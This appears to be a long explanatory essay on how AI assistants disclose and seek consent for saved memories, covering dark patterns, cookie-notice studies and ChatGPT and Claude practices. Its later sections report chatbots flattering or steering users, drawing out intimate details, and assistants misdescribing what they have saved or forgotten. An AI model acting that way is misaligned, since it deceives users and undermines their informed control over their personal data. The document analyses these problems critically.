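Suppose a filter catches 80% of sensitive entries and wrongly flags 5% of the others (both rates are invented for illustration). Of the 2,050 entries in the audit, about 144 were sensitive. The filter would catch 115 of these and miss 29. It would also flag 95 ordinary entries, so nearly half of the questions it prompted would be unnecessary. If it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary entries, each person would get seven or eight questions, more than three-quarters of them unnecessary. Sensitive entries are rare, so even a modest error rate on ordinary entries makes a large share of the questions unnecessary.

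A false alarm wastes a few seconds and loses some goodwill, whereas a miss leaves a health note on file without the user's knowledge. This is a reason to make the filter cautious, but not so cautious that false alarms lead users to dismiss the question. An assistant can also limit the damage from misses by giving all unflagged entries an expiry date and including them in the summary.

Legal definitions of sensitive data leave out much of what people would want to know about. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of entries. Most of these entries recorded wishes and preferences, but about 14% described emotions, including one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family. None of the GDPR's special categories clearly covers loneliness. Treating emotions as sensitive would add about two questions per person, which seems a reasonable burden.

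A harder objection is that facts that are harmless individually can be revealing together. Suppose an assistant saves "User now cooks for one", "User is looking for a smaller flat" and "User wants to know what solicitors charge". The rule doesn't require the assistant to ask the user about any of these, yet together they strongly suggest a divorce. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed feared that such fragments would combine into a "comprehensive profile".

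Hossain and colleagues studied a similar problem with agents, where each step looks permissible but the sequence does something the user has forbidden. Their remedy was to state the combined effect. An assistant could do the same by applying the rule to the whole profile whenever it changes and asking the user about any conclusion that has become sensitive, even if no single entry is sensitive.

The assistant has to draw a conclusion from the user's saved notes before it can ask about it. A notice like "Your notes suggest you may be getting divorced. Keep them?" would alarm many people, and it might be wrong. A gentler notice would show the related entries side by side, without a conclusion, and ask whether the user wants to keep them together. Storing topics separately also helps, because the assistant can't combine facts it never sees together. No notice solves this problem completely,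 which is a reason to save less as well.

### What ChatGPT and Claude show

Claude's notices come closest to following the rule. Anthropic says that a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something sensitive. Users should be more likely to see it there than in a bar at the top of the screen, because it is close to where they type next. It also doesn't interrupt the conversation.

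But Claude notifies the user when it saves a note, not before. The user agreed to let it save notes on sensitive topics as a whole, possibly months earlier, so if they miss a notice, the note stays on file. Declining also makes Claude remove all the sensitive items it has already saved, so someone who objects to a note about an antidepressant could lose a useful one about a nut allergy.

Anthropic describes no notice when Claude saves a memory about an everyday topic, but users can read the saved entries in a list in the settings. This is close to the lowest level of the rule. Anthropic also mentions a monthly recap that Claude builds from chat history, but doesn't say whether the recap lists new memories. Anthropic describes no special treatment of inferences.

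| Event | ChatGPT, late 2024 | ChatGPT, October 2026 | Claude, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves an everyday fact | "Memory updated" label | No notice described | No notice described |
| Saves a sensitive fact | The same label | No notice described | Notice above the message box, if the user has allowed such topics |
| Uses earlier conversations | Nothing comparable yet | Sources may appear below the reply | Links to the chats it used |

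ChatGPT has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it told users when it saved a memory but not when it used one, and a participant in the Zhang study complained about this. It now shows some uses, but OpenAI describes no message when the memory summary changes. Users need notice of both saving and use, because a notice at the time of saving lets them stop a memory before it does harm, while one at the time of use explains an odd answer but may come too late to prevent harm.

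The 2024 label was also the same for every entry. With 32 saves for each sensitive pair, users had good reason to stop looking at it, so bringing it back unchanged would help less than one might expect.

### When there is no single moment of saving

A background process such as ChatGPT's dreaming has no obvious place for a label, but it still saves each new version of the profile at a particular time. Anthropic's older memory system, which some business customers still have, rewrites its summary every 24 hours, for example. At each update, a company can compare the old version with the new one and tell users what has changed.

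Many of the differences will be trivial, because a language model rarely phrases the same thing the same way twice. Users should be notified when the model adds a line about depression, but not when it rewrites an upcoming trip as a past one. The comparison therefore has to look for changes in meaning, which raises the problem of misclassification again.

The start of the next conversation is the obvious time to report a change, but the user has come to do something else, and someone may be sitting next to them. A message reading "I've noted that you may be depressed" could expose the fact it is meant to protect. "One health-related update is waiting for you" is safer, and the user can open it in private, but it is less informative and some people will never open it.

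For that reason, an assistant should not use a sensitive conclusion until the user has confirmed it. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating an assistant's inferences as hypotheses for the user to check. In the recipe case, a proposed entry such as "User is managing depression" would stay in a queue and not influence any answer. If the user didn't respond within, say, a month, the company would delete it.

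Less sensitive changes can go into a summary, and it makes sense to send it after a set number of changes rather than on a fixed schedule. A heavy user might see one every two weeks and an occasional user twice a year. A fixed schedule would produce messages like "Nothing new this month", which would train people to ignore the next one.

A visible label on answers that draw on the profile gives users another chance to notice its use. ChatGPT's Sources come close, but users have to tap them to see the details. When a reply relies on an inference, a brief explanation in the reply itself would be more informative, such as "I've kept this simple because you seemed short of time last week." If including the explanation would make the answer sound strange, the assistant probably shouldn't use the memory.

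### Alerts to parents and the police

The rule does not seem to fit some actions, such as alerting a parent or referring a user to the police. These actions are highly sensitive, impossible to take back and usually unexpected, so by the reasoning above the company should ask the user first, which makes no sense if the user may be about to hurt someone.

When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said that trained staff would review signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's chats and could contact the parents. A month earlier, it had said that reviewers might refer cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not then referring cases of self-harm.

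A company can disclose such a practice to all users without alerting a particular user when it acts. Only the alert can defeat the purpose of the practice, so an emergency doesn't justify a vague general disclosure. Users should be able to find out what triggers a review, whether a person makes the decision, and whom the company may contact.

OpenAI's current help page warns users that even with memory off, ChatGPT may draw on what it knows about them for "limited safety and security uses" when the danger is unusually serious. The same applies to temporary chats, which otherwise neither create nor update memories. OpenAI is right to disclose this, but the page doesn't explain what these uses are, and few people will see the warning there. Someone who opens a temporary chat to say something painful may reasonably assume that nobody will act on it. A short notice beside the button that opens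 the chat would reach them at the right time. For a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the natural time to explain is when the accounts are connected, and both should get the same explanation.

Whether to tell the person at the time depends on the kind of action. A teenager whose parents receive an alert will usually hear about it from them within minutes. If the assistant tells the teenager first, they can prepare, or say that a parent is the reason for their distress and that an alert would put them in danger. But a warning might lead someone in crisis to hide or to act sooner. The better default is probably to tell the teenager when the alert goes out, unless the reviewer has a specific reason to think this would increase the danger.

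When a user threatens someone else, the default should be to withhold advance notice from the user. Notice could help the user carry out the threat or destroy evidence, and the possible victim has no say in the decision. But the reasons for secrecy usually fade, so the reviewer could record why the company is withholding notice and set a date to reconsider. A novelist whose murder scene led to a police visit would then eventually learn what happened and be able to challenge it. If the police or a court prohibits disclosure, the company has to wait until they lift the restriction.

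These defaults rest on judgment, since the experiments on cookie notices and permission prompts involved nothing comparable. The 2011 Stanford post considers a related problem, police demands for people's emails. It suggests notifying the people concerned so that they can object, and publishing the total number of demands. Assistant companies could likewise publish how many alerts and referrals they make and how many were mistaken. The public would then know how common these actions are, and the companies wouldn't have to warn anyone under review.

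## Spotting disclosures that mislead

A notice can appear at the right moment, in a place where people look, and still mislead them. Suppose a user asking for recipes mentions taking an antidepressant, and a box appears with a large "Accept" button below this text: "Want even better recipes? Let me remember what matters to you." Nothing in the box is false, but few people would guess from it that the assistant might bring up their medication while they are drafting a job application.

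A misleading disclosure is a dark pattern, a design that works against users' interests or intentions. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". European regulators now prefer "deceptive design pattern", which means much the same.

### Persuasion, poor design and dark patterns

*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur et al., 2021) compares 19 definitions of dark patterns from research papers, legislation and official reports, and finds surprisingly little agreement. Eight refer to the designer's intent, and ten mention neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user. Several describe dark patterns as tricks, although some of the best-known examples hide nothing. For example, a refusal button reading "No thanks, I like boring recipes" openly tries to shame people into agreeing.

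According to Mathur and colleagues, the examples all alter either the choices people have or the information they get. Burying the "off" switch makes one choice harder than the other, and failing to mention that a note can affect conversations about work distorts the information.

Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgment, while manipulation bypasses it. "If you save your nut allergy, you won't have to mention it again" is persuasion because it gives a true reason that the user can weigh. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and some count an irresistible incentive as manipulation even when the person fully understands what is happening.

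Poor design is hard to distinguish from a dark pattern because both confuse people. The direction of people's mistakes can help tell them apart. If a confusing settings page leads as many people to turn memory off by accident as to leave it on by accident, it is probably just poorly designed. If nearly all the mistakes leave memory on, the company benefits from the confusion and has little reason to fix it.

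People also disagree about why dark patterns are wrong, which matters in borderline cases. Suppose someone taps "Accept" on the vague box but would have agreed to a clear request too. If dark patterns are wrong because they leave users worse off, the design did little harm. If they are wrong because they violate autonomy, the user's right to act on their own reasons, the design still failed, because the user never decided whether to have a lasting note kept about their health.

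Mathur and colleagues describe both tests and add two more. Under these, a design is also wrong if it harms society as a whole, for instance by making it harder to leave for a competitor, or if it undermines a particular law. The legal test is the easiest to measure, but it gives no reason to think the law is right. The welfare test requires knowing what users would have preferred, which is often unclear even to them. Under the autonomy test, almost any influence can count as wrong, including a default that helps people.

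Autonomy seems the better starting point for disclosures, since they exist to let people make informed decisions. Welfare is more useful for deciding which problems to fix first. Vague notices about a soup recipe and a diagnosis are equally uninformative, but the one about the diagnosis could lead to someone losing their job.

### A checklist from the regulators

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) list 16 types of dark pattern in six groups. CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, published a short version in March 2026, *Typology of deceptive patterns practices* (2026). Both concern social media, but the types apply easily to a chat window. The table lists questions based on these types that a reviewer can ask about a memory feature, with invented examples of failures.

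| Group and type | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Overloading:** continuous prompting | Does the request come back after a refusal? | "Turn on memory?" appears in every new chat until the user agrees |
| Privacy maze | Must users visit many pages to see everything? | Saved notes, past chats and connected apps have separate pages, with no overview |
| Too many options | Are there more choices than people can handle? | Forty topic switches without explanations |
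| **Skipping:** deceptive snugness | Does the most invasive option start selected? | Memory for health topics starts on |
| Look over there | Does something else compete for attention? | The notice shares a box with a button for a new image tool |
| **Stirring:** emotional steering | Does the wording make people feel good or guilty instead of informing them? | "Let me get to know the real you", with no mention of what the assistant keeps |
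| Hidden in plain sight | Does the styling favour the invasive option? | A large "Accept" sits beside a small grey switch already set to "on" |
| **Obstructing:** dead end | Does every link lead to what it promises? | "Manage memory" opens an empty page in the mobile app |
| Longer than necessary | Does refusing take more steps than agreeing? | One tap turns memory on, but the "off" switch is four menus deep |
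| Misleading action | Does each button do what people expect? | "Forget this chat" removes the chat from the list but keeps the notes taken from it |
| **Fickle:** lacking hierarchy | Is the information in one clear order? | Three help pages explain memory in three different ways |
| Decontextualising | Is the control where people would look? | The memory switch is under "Appearance" |
| Inconsistent interface | Does it work the same way everywhere? | Users can delete notes on the web but not on a phone |
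| Language discontinuity | Is the notice in the user's language? | The assistant chats in Polish, but the memory notice is in English |
| **Left in the dark:** conflicting information | Do the notice and the settings agree? | The notice gives a limit of 30 days, and the settings page gives none |
| Ambiguous wording | Could a reader tell what will happen? | "We may use your chats to improve your experience" |

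The guidelines link each type to articles of the GDPR. An "off" control that takes longer to reach than the "on" control conflicts with the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. An invasive default conflicts with data protection by default. The EDPB wants regulators to assess breaches case by case, while CNIL describes every type in its list as infringing at least one GDPR principle.

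Some types, especially in the "fickle" group, could easily be accidents. A missing Polish translation is probably due to a tight budget rather than an intent to mislead. It still belongs on the list because a user who can't read the notice hasn't been informed.

Good notices can also look like continuous prompting. The previous section recommended that the assistant ask before saving anything sensitive, so a user who mentions several health problems would see several questions. This becomes continuous prompting only if the assistant asks again when the user mentions something they already refused to save, such as an antidepressant they take. Each question should therefore let the user stop all questions about health, after which the assistant saves no health information.

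The guidelines also recommend that companies explain the consequences of a choice neutrally, use the same words for the same thing everywhere, and put links to settings beside the text about them. Companies can group options that serve one purpose if users can still change each one individually. Claude's single switch for all sensitive topics does not meet this recommendation.

Readers can use a checklist to find suspicious features, but it doesn't measure how much each one matters. The best evidence on that comes from experiments on cookie notices and online sales.

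### How much misleading designs change people's choices

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues wrote a program for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* to inspect cookie notices on the UK's 10,000 most visited websites. In September 2019 it captured notices from the five most common suppliers on 680 sites. The researchers checked the notices against three minimal legal conditions: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could start ticked.

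Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 56.2% had pre-ticked boxes. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent. The true compliance rate was probably lower, because the program couldn't assess colours, button sizes or whether the text made sense. These figures are old and cover one kind of notice, so they don't show how common such designs are in AI assistants, but they do show that companies can adopt consent tools on a large scale without obtaining valid consent.

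The same team then tested how people respond to consent boxes. Forty participants in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them eight designs, four times each, during their normal browsing. When the first page lacked a "reject all" button, the share of people who accepted rose by 22 percentage points for boxes that blocked the page and by 23 points for banners that didn't.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all users agree when "yes" and "no" are equally easy to reach. If hiding "no" raises this to 72%, then 22 of every 72 agreements in the company's consent records, or about three in ten, exist only because "no" was hidden, and the company can't tell which ones.

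Participants stayed on the first page in 93.1% of cases, although seven of the eight designs had a link to more options. Nouwens and colleagues conclude that anything needing an extra click "might as well not exist". For a memory notice, this means a "Manage preferences" link is no substitute for a "Don't save" button.

Listing the purposes of the tracking, the companies involved or both on the first page lowered acceptance by 9 to 20 percentage points compared with showing only the main buttons. People may have disliked what they read, or the length of the list may have put them off. Blocking the page made no difference to how many people accepted, but people ignored banners more than three times as often as boxes that blocked the page.

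Nouwens and colleagues recruited many of their participants through a computer science mailing list, and most participants were young and university-educated. The researchers regard this sample as a best case, because such people should understand consent boxes better than average. Even so, when participants saw a chart of their own answers, 25 indicated that those answers fell short of what they ideally wanted. They most often gave the design of the boxes as the reason.

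In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered people a dubious service using a neutral design, a mild dark pattern or an aggressive one. The mild version more than doubled the share who signed up, and the aggressive version almost quadrupled it but also made people angry. The mild version mostly went unnoticed.

A company that looks for dark patterns in its complaints will miss the mild ones, because users will send angry messages about a box that reappears ten times but probably not about a slightly larger "Accept" button.

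Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild patterns, though well-educated people were far from immune. Education is only a rough measure of how much someone knows about assistants, since a surgeon may have no idea what one stores. But the difference suggests that an average can hide a group of users whom the design affects much more.

### When the assistant does the asking

Consent buttons and checkboxes look the same to every user, and a lawyer can check them before release. When an assistant asks for consent in conversation, a language model generates the wording, which can differ for each user. The request also comes from an assistant that has just been helpful and friendly.

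Regulators were already concerned about chatty wording in ordinary interfaces. National Law Review cites an example from the EDPB's guidelines in which a social network encourages people to upload a profile photo with the line "No need to go to the hairdresser's first." The EDPB worries that this could sway users who had already decided not to share a picture. An assistant could do the same by saying "I'd love to remember this, so I can look after you properly." This presents saving a record as an act of friendship, so refusing may feel rude.

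Timing can add to the pressure. An earlier CNIL list, which Mathur and colleagues discuss, includes "last minute consent", where a company asks when the person is in a hurry and in a weak position to refuse. Someone describing a panic attack at two in the morning is in an even weaker position. If the assistant asks then whether it may remember the attack, the user may agree in order to be comforted. The assistant can hold the note unsaved and ask in a later, calmer conversation, or discard the note.

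*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice manipulation in conversation. It first sorted 482 reported incidents involving chatbots and language models into 11 types of dark pattern. Two are closely related to memory. In one, the model brings up intimate topics without being asked, which draws out personal details. In the other, it builds a profile of the user's beliefs or preferences over a long conversation, and the user doesn't realise what it has inferred.

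The researchers then showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral reply for each type and interviewed them. Participants easily spotted intrusive questions, false claims to authority and commercial bias. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which resemble how chatbots normally talk. Some recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway, because they found it comforting or entertaining.

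All the participants were under 30 and had used a language model at least five times in the past month, so the study didn't include true beginners. They also compared replies side by side, which makes manipulation easier to see than it would be during an ordinary task such as planning dinner.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested people in a setting closer to ordinary use. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of dark patterns, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones.

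Some participants also had a separate program, an animated dog, that monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected a dark pattern. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any help and 53.7% with brief warnings. When the warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other two rates. Explaining the tactics beforehand had no significant effect.

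The brief warnings changed what people did, but people didn't flag more messages or report more awareness. A warning can therefore help people who couldn't explain afterwards what was wrong. It doesn't always help, though. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference.

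Neither study tested an assistant that asked for permission to remember something, so the size of the effect on memory requests is unknown. But their results make it hard to justify relying on users to notice a slanted request. A safer design lets the model propose a note, but has the interface show the permission request in fixed wording that the company has reviewed. Users can still ask the assistant how memory works, which is often the easiest way for a novice to learn.

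### When an assistant is wrong about its own memory

An assistant that answers such questions can answer them wrongly. There are several ways this could happen in the recipe case:

- The assistant replies "Got it, I'll remember that" but saves nothing. This is harmless for a favourite soup and dangerous for a nut allergy.
- The user asks whether it saved the antidepressant. The assistant says no, and a background process adds it to the profile that night.
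- The user asks it to forget the antidepressant. It agrees, but removes only one of two notes that mention the drug.
- The user asks why the recipes avoid grapefruit, and the assistant gives a plausible reason that has nothing to do with the stored note that caused it.

These errors can happen because a language model answers from the text in front of it, which may not include an accurate record of what the system has stored. ChatGPT's original memory tool confirmed each save to the model, but a background update can happen after the conversation ends. A model that answers "No, I haven't saved that" is then predicting the behavior of another part of the system.

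The audits of ChatGPT's saved notes don't show how often this happens, because they examined what the system stored, not how it described its memory. Anecdotes don't show it either: ChatGPT's explanation for the Half Moon Bay sign in Willison's picture was plausible, but an invented one would have sounded equally plausible.

A wrong answer about what an assistant has saved is worse than a wrong answer about an everyday topic, because the user is asking in order to decide what to do next. A user who is told that the assistant has saved nothing has no reason to open the settings and check. Even a user who does check may find a summary that leaves things out.

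Developers have published rules that bear on this. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deception includes false impressions that a model creates with technically true statements or selective framing. By that standard, Claude should not describe only the benefits of memory when a user is deciding whether to turn it on.

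Rules like these help, but they concern what a model tells people when it has the facts. A model that can't see the stored notes could follow a rule against lying and still be wrong. It needs access to the notes or an instruction to admit that it can't tell. The rules also describe what a company wants from its model, which training may not fully achieve, and they don't apply to a button a designer put next to the chat.

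The most reliable fix is to base disclosures on the system's records rather than the model's account. When a user asks what the assistant has saved, the system can look up the entries and display them. The assistant should say "I'll remember that" only after the system has confirmed a save. If an update is still pending, the assistant could say, "I haven't saved this so far, but a summary of this chat may include it. You can stop that here."

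### Whether intent matters

One might object that none of these errors is a dark pattern, because nobody designed them. Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as the work of designers who "knowingly confuse users", and a model that happens to praise memory too warmly has no such designer. On this view, the term would be useless as a criticism if it covered both deliberate deception and accidental error.

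People reasonably judge a company more harshly for planning to mislead them than for misleading them without noticing. Intent can also affect the size of a penalty.

But intent is a poor test of a notice. The recipe user who agrees to a lasting health record without realising it is in the same position whether a manager planned the wording or a model generated it. Intent is also very hard to prove from outside a company. For these reasons, Shi and colleagues include manipulation that nobody intended, and focus on its effect on users. The law has moved in a similar direction. California's definition covers interfaces with the "substantial effect" of impairing people's choices, and a bill in the US Congress proposed covering either the purpose or the effect.

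Training makes the distinction between planned and accidental misleading disclosures less clear. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate flattery highly, so a model can learn to flatter even though nobody asked for it. Suppose a company rewarded its model whenever a user agreed to turn memory on. The model would probably learn whatever wording worked best, including wording that no employee had chosen or would have dared to write.

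An effects test would fail every disclosure if one confused user were enough, because some people will misread any notice. US consumer law deals with this by asking whether a practice would mislead a typical reasonable consumer. For memory notices, it also helps to ask whether the misunderstandings mostly favour the company and whether a practical alternative would reduce them. If the answer to both is yes, the notice needs changing, whatever its history.

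A company may not have meant its assistant to tell users that it had forgotten something it still held. But once the company learns of the problem from its own tests or users' complaints, leaving it unfixed is a decision, and what the company knew largely takes the place of what it intended.

### Two notices for the recipe user

In both versions below, the user has just received a week of recipes after mentioning the antidepressant. The first notice is misleading.

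> **Your recipes are about to get even better!**
>
> I can remember the little things that make you *you*, so you never have to repeat yourself.
>
> *Large green button:* **Sounds great!**
>
> *Small grey link:* Manage preferences

The link opens a settings page, and the memory switch is two menus further down, already on. Closing the box leaves it on.

The second notice is fair. "ExampleCo" stands for the company that runs the assistant.

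> **Save this health information for future chats?**
>
> "User takes an antidepressant"
>
> ExampleCo would use this note to personalise answers in any conversation, including ones about work. You can delete it at any time under Settings, Memory.
>
> *Two buttons of the same size:* **Yes, save this health information** and **No, don't save it**

Closing this box saves nothing, and the recipes stay on the screen whatever the user does.

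Every sentence in the first notice could be true, but it misleads by leaving out that the information is about health and by describing psychiatric medication as "little things". The fair version shows the exact note, so the user can judge its wording as well as the idea of saving it. Someone who takes the drug for migraines might be happy to save "Avoid grapefruit" instead.

The first notice mentions a benefit but no drawback. The second also gives a useful-sounding purpose, but the words "including ones about work" disclose the consequence most likely to surprise the user. Adding "This could embarrass you in front of your colleagues" would also be emotional steering, because it would try to frighten the user into refusing.

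The buttons differ even more than the words. In the first notice, agreeing takes one tap, refusing takes at least four, and doing nothing counts as agreement. In the second, either answer takes one tap and doing nothing counts as refusal. The first notice is also written in the assistant's voice, so "Sounds great!" feels like a reply to a friend. The second is written in the company's name because the company will hold the information.

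The fair notice will almost certainly get fewer agreements. If the result from the cookie experiment carried over, adding the missing option to refuse would alone lower the agreement rate by around 20 percentage points. A product team with a target for how many people have memory on will see that as a failure and will be tempted to restore the first version one small change at a time, perhaps starting with the colour of a button.

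## Getting meaningful consent from novice users

In the fair notice above, ExampleCo asks whether to save "User takes an antidepressant" for future chats. Someone who thinks assistants forget everything when a chat ends could read the whole notice, tap "Yes" and still be shocked when the antidepressant comes up a month later. Whether that tap counts as meaningful consent depends on what the user thought would happen, so a company needs to know what novices believe about memory before asking for their consent.

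### What novices believe about memory

An AI assistant product stores memories outside the model and copies some of them into the model's context. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes people make about this. Some think the assistant records and learns from every chat, and others think it starts each reply from nothing.

Zhang and colleagues heard versions of both mistakes in their 18 interviews. They sorted the answers into four mental models, or ideas of how something works. The last column of the table suggests what each group would need from a notice.

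| What people believe | What they expect as a result | What the notice should make clear |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lasts as long as one chat window | Private remarks disappear when they open a new chat | New chats can use the note, even months later |
| Chats become part of the model's training data | Their words stay in the model for good and may reach strangers | Where the company keeps the note, and whether it also trains on chats |
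| The assistant summarises chats and picks out what to keep | Roughly what happens, though they may assume it picks well | The exact wording of the note |
| They don't know | Anything | One concrete example |

People who thought the assistant forgot everything when a chat ended would open a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction. ChatGPT did work that way until 2024, so some of them may have had outdated knowledge. An AI researcher who had never used the memory feature was among those who admitted they didn't know how it worked.

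A recipe user who wrongly expects the remark to vanish will agree too easily, while one who fears that strangers will see it may refuse a useful note. A company therefore can't treat a high refusal rate as proof that people understood the question.

The participants were all aged 19 to 27, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many held each belief. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) attributes the one-chat belief to most users, but these interviews can't establish that. Companies' explanations may add to the confusion. Dash and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation described memories as details users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but also stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

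*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026), a University of Georgia study, reports interviews with 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They thought its memory was more detailed and accurate than a person's, and that it never forgot. Their belief in its accuracy is worrying because the Dash audit found guesses among the saved notes. Twenty interviews can't show how common the surprise is, but they do show that people can use ChatGPT without a realistic idea of what it has kept.

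People also overestimate what privacy controls undo. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Only 15 (7%) had opted out of letting the company train models on their chats, and fewer than a third knew they could. Shown a mocked-up opt-out switch, 54% correctly expected it to affect only future training. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing. More than 40% expected that deleting their chats would make the model lose, within days, what it had learned from them.

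The survey covered training and deletion rather than memory, it relied on self-reports, and over 70% of the sample had been through higher education. But the error probably matters for memory too, because people feel safer agreeing when they think they can take everything back. One participant described the general problem as "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

Users who are confused about this can still care about privacy. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive.

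### Four conditions for consent

In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove calls privacy consent meaningful when people are informed, free from coercion and undue manipulation, and able to weigh the pros and cons. Much of the theory behind this comes from medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally permits a doctor to do something, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. The second is permission that counts under an institution's rules, such as a properly signed form.

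A patient can sign a hospital's consent form without meaningfully consenting, because they misunderstood the operation. Similarly, a company's log of users' taps can meet the GDPR's definition of consent even though many of those users had no idea what they were agreeing to.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that people consent to an action as described, not to everything it involves. Fully specific consent is therefore impossible, since any description leaves something out. She thinks the point of asking for consent is to protect people from deception and coercion, and that this requires giving them control over how much information they receive and the chance to change their minds.

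Together, these accounts suggest that consent is meaningful only if users understand what they are agreeing to, agree voluntarily, agree to something specific and can withdraw their agreement. The recipe user who thinks the note will disappear when the window closes does not meet the first condition, however clearly the button is labelled.

Consent is voluntary only if the user can freely refuse, and refusing gets harder over time. On the first day, a user can easily turn down a note, because the assistant can write the recipes without keeping anything. Two years later, the same user may put up with a change they dislike because leaving would mean starting again. In Tulane University's *It Knows Me*, a member of staff describes offering students a free AI platform with the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT. One student explained, "It knows me," and many kept paying $20 a month for ChatGPT.

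O'Neill's point about descriptions explains why consent must be for something specific. ExampleCo could truthfully describe the antidepressant note as "a dietary need" or as "information about your mental health". Someone who agrees to the first description has not agreed to the second, even though the database entry is the same. If memory synthesis later turns the note into "User is managing depression", the company needs to ask again, because that is a new claim the user has never seen.

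A delete button alone is not enough to let users withdraw consent. If a user deletes a note that the assistant has already used to write a profile, the information remains in the profile. One of Zhang's participants doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database, and nothing on the screen could have shown whether it did.

### How much does a person have to understand?

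Most patients couldn't explain how an anaesthetic works, but their consent to surgery is still considered valid. They do need to know that they will be unconscious, that there is a small risk of serious harm, and that they shouldn't drive home. Similarly, US rules on research with human subjects, quoted by Solove, require researchers to provide "the information that a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part.

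For memory, users likewise need to know only the few consequences that would change some people's answer. The recipe user needs to know that the note will last beyond this chat, which conversations it can affect, who else might see it, and how to delete it. They don't need to know how the note gets into the model's context or whether the product finds notes by searching for similar words.

People seem to care more about consequences than about mechanisms. In the Malki survey, 74% of respondents were not at all or only slightly concerned about a company training its models on a user's chats, but 52% were quite or very concerned about a company selling insights from someone's health questions to advertisers. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the two scenarios differ in substance as well as in vividness. Still, a notice that explains only the technical process may leave out what people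 would object to.

Users who misunderstand the mechanism will also misunderstand its consequences. A user who thinks chats go into the training data will expect strangers to see the note unless the company corrects that belief. A notice therefore needs to explain enough of the mechanism to rule out the common mistakes, and interviews like Zhang's help identify them.

Choosing which consequences to disclose also takes judgment. "Anyone who can open your account can read this" is irrelevant to someone who lives alone, but it may be the only line that matters to someone with a controlling partner. A company can't list everything, so it should favour outcomes that are serious for some users over ones that mildly inconvenience everyone. The section "Testing whether a disclosure works" covers how to check that people have understood the consequences.

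### The case against relying on consent

Sceptics doubt that a better notice can rescue consent. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Consent justifies keeping someone's data only if that person understood the choice and really had one.
2. People cannot foresee how companies will combine facts about them.
3. They receive more requests than they can consider.
4. They often have no acceptable alternative to agreeing.
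5. Better notices do not solve these problems.
6. Most consent to the use of personal data therefore justifies very little.

Solove uses himself as an example of how hard it is to foresee the consequences of consent. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, he doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. He also imagines a shopper who accepts a 10% discount for letting a shop track what she looks at. She gets the discount at once, but any harm depends on what she searches for later and on an algorithm she can't inspect. In an earlier article, *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that the harms of sharing data build up across many decisions, so judging each decision separately misses most of them.

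Barocas and Nissenbaum argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that users' ignorance is only part of the problem. Much of the value of large datasets lies in uses that nobody has thought of yet, so a company can't describe them in advance. Other people's consent can also expose someone who refused. The US retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had signed up to its baby registry, then looked for the same pattern among its other customers to find women who were likely to be pregnant. An assistant company could learn from consenting users which questions tend to go with depression, then apply that pattern to a user who had refused to let it save anything about their health.

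The number of requests is another obstacle. Thousands of organisations collect data about the same person, and Solove points out that the GDPR multiplies the requests by requiring separate consent for each purpose. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that consent works best when requests are rare, the possible harm is easy to imagine, and people have a reason to take the choice seriously. A cookie notice meets none of these conditions. A request to save a health note can come closer, provided the assistant doesn't also ask before saving trivial details.

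Many services make people accept all the terms or stay away, and staying away can mean missing out on work or friends. Richards and Hartzog also observe that companies have strong incentives to obtain consent, so they design interfaces to extract it. The argument that users lack alternatives is weakest for memory, because an assistant can answer questions without storing anything about the person, and if users have no real alternative, it is usually because the company chose not to offer one.

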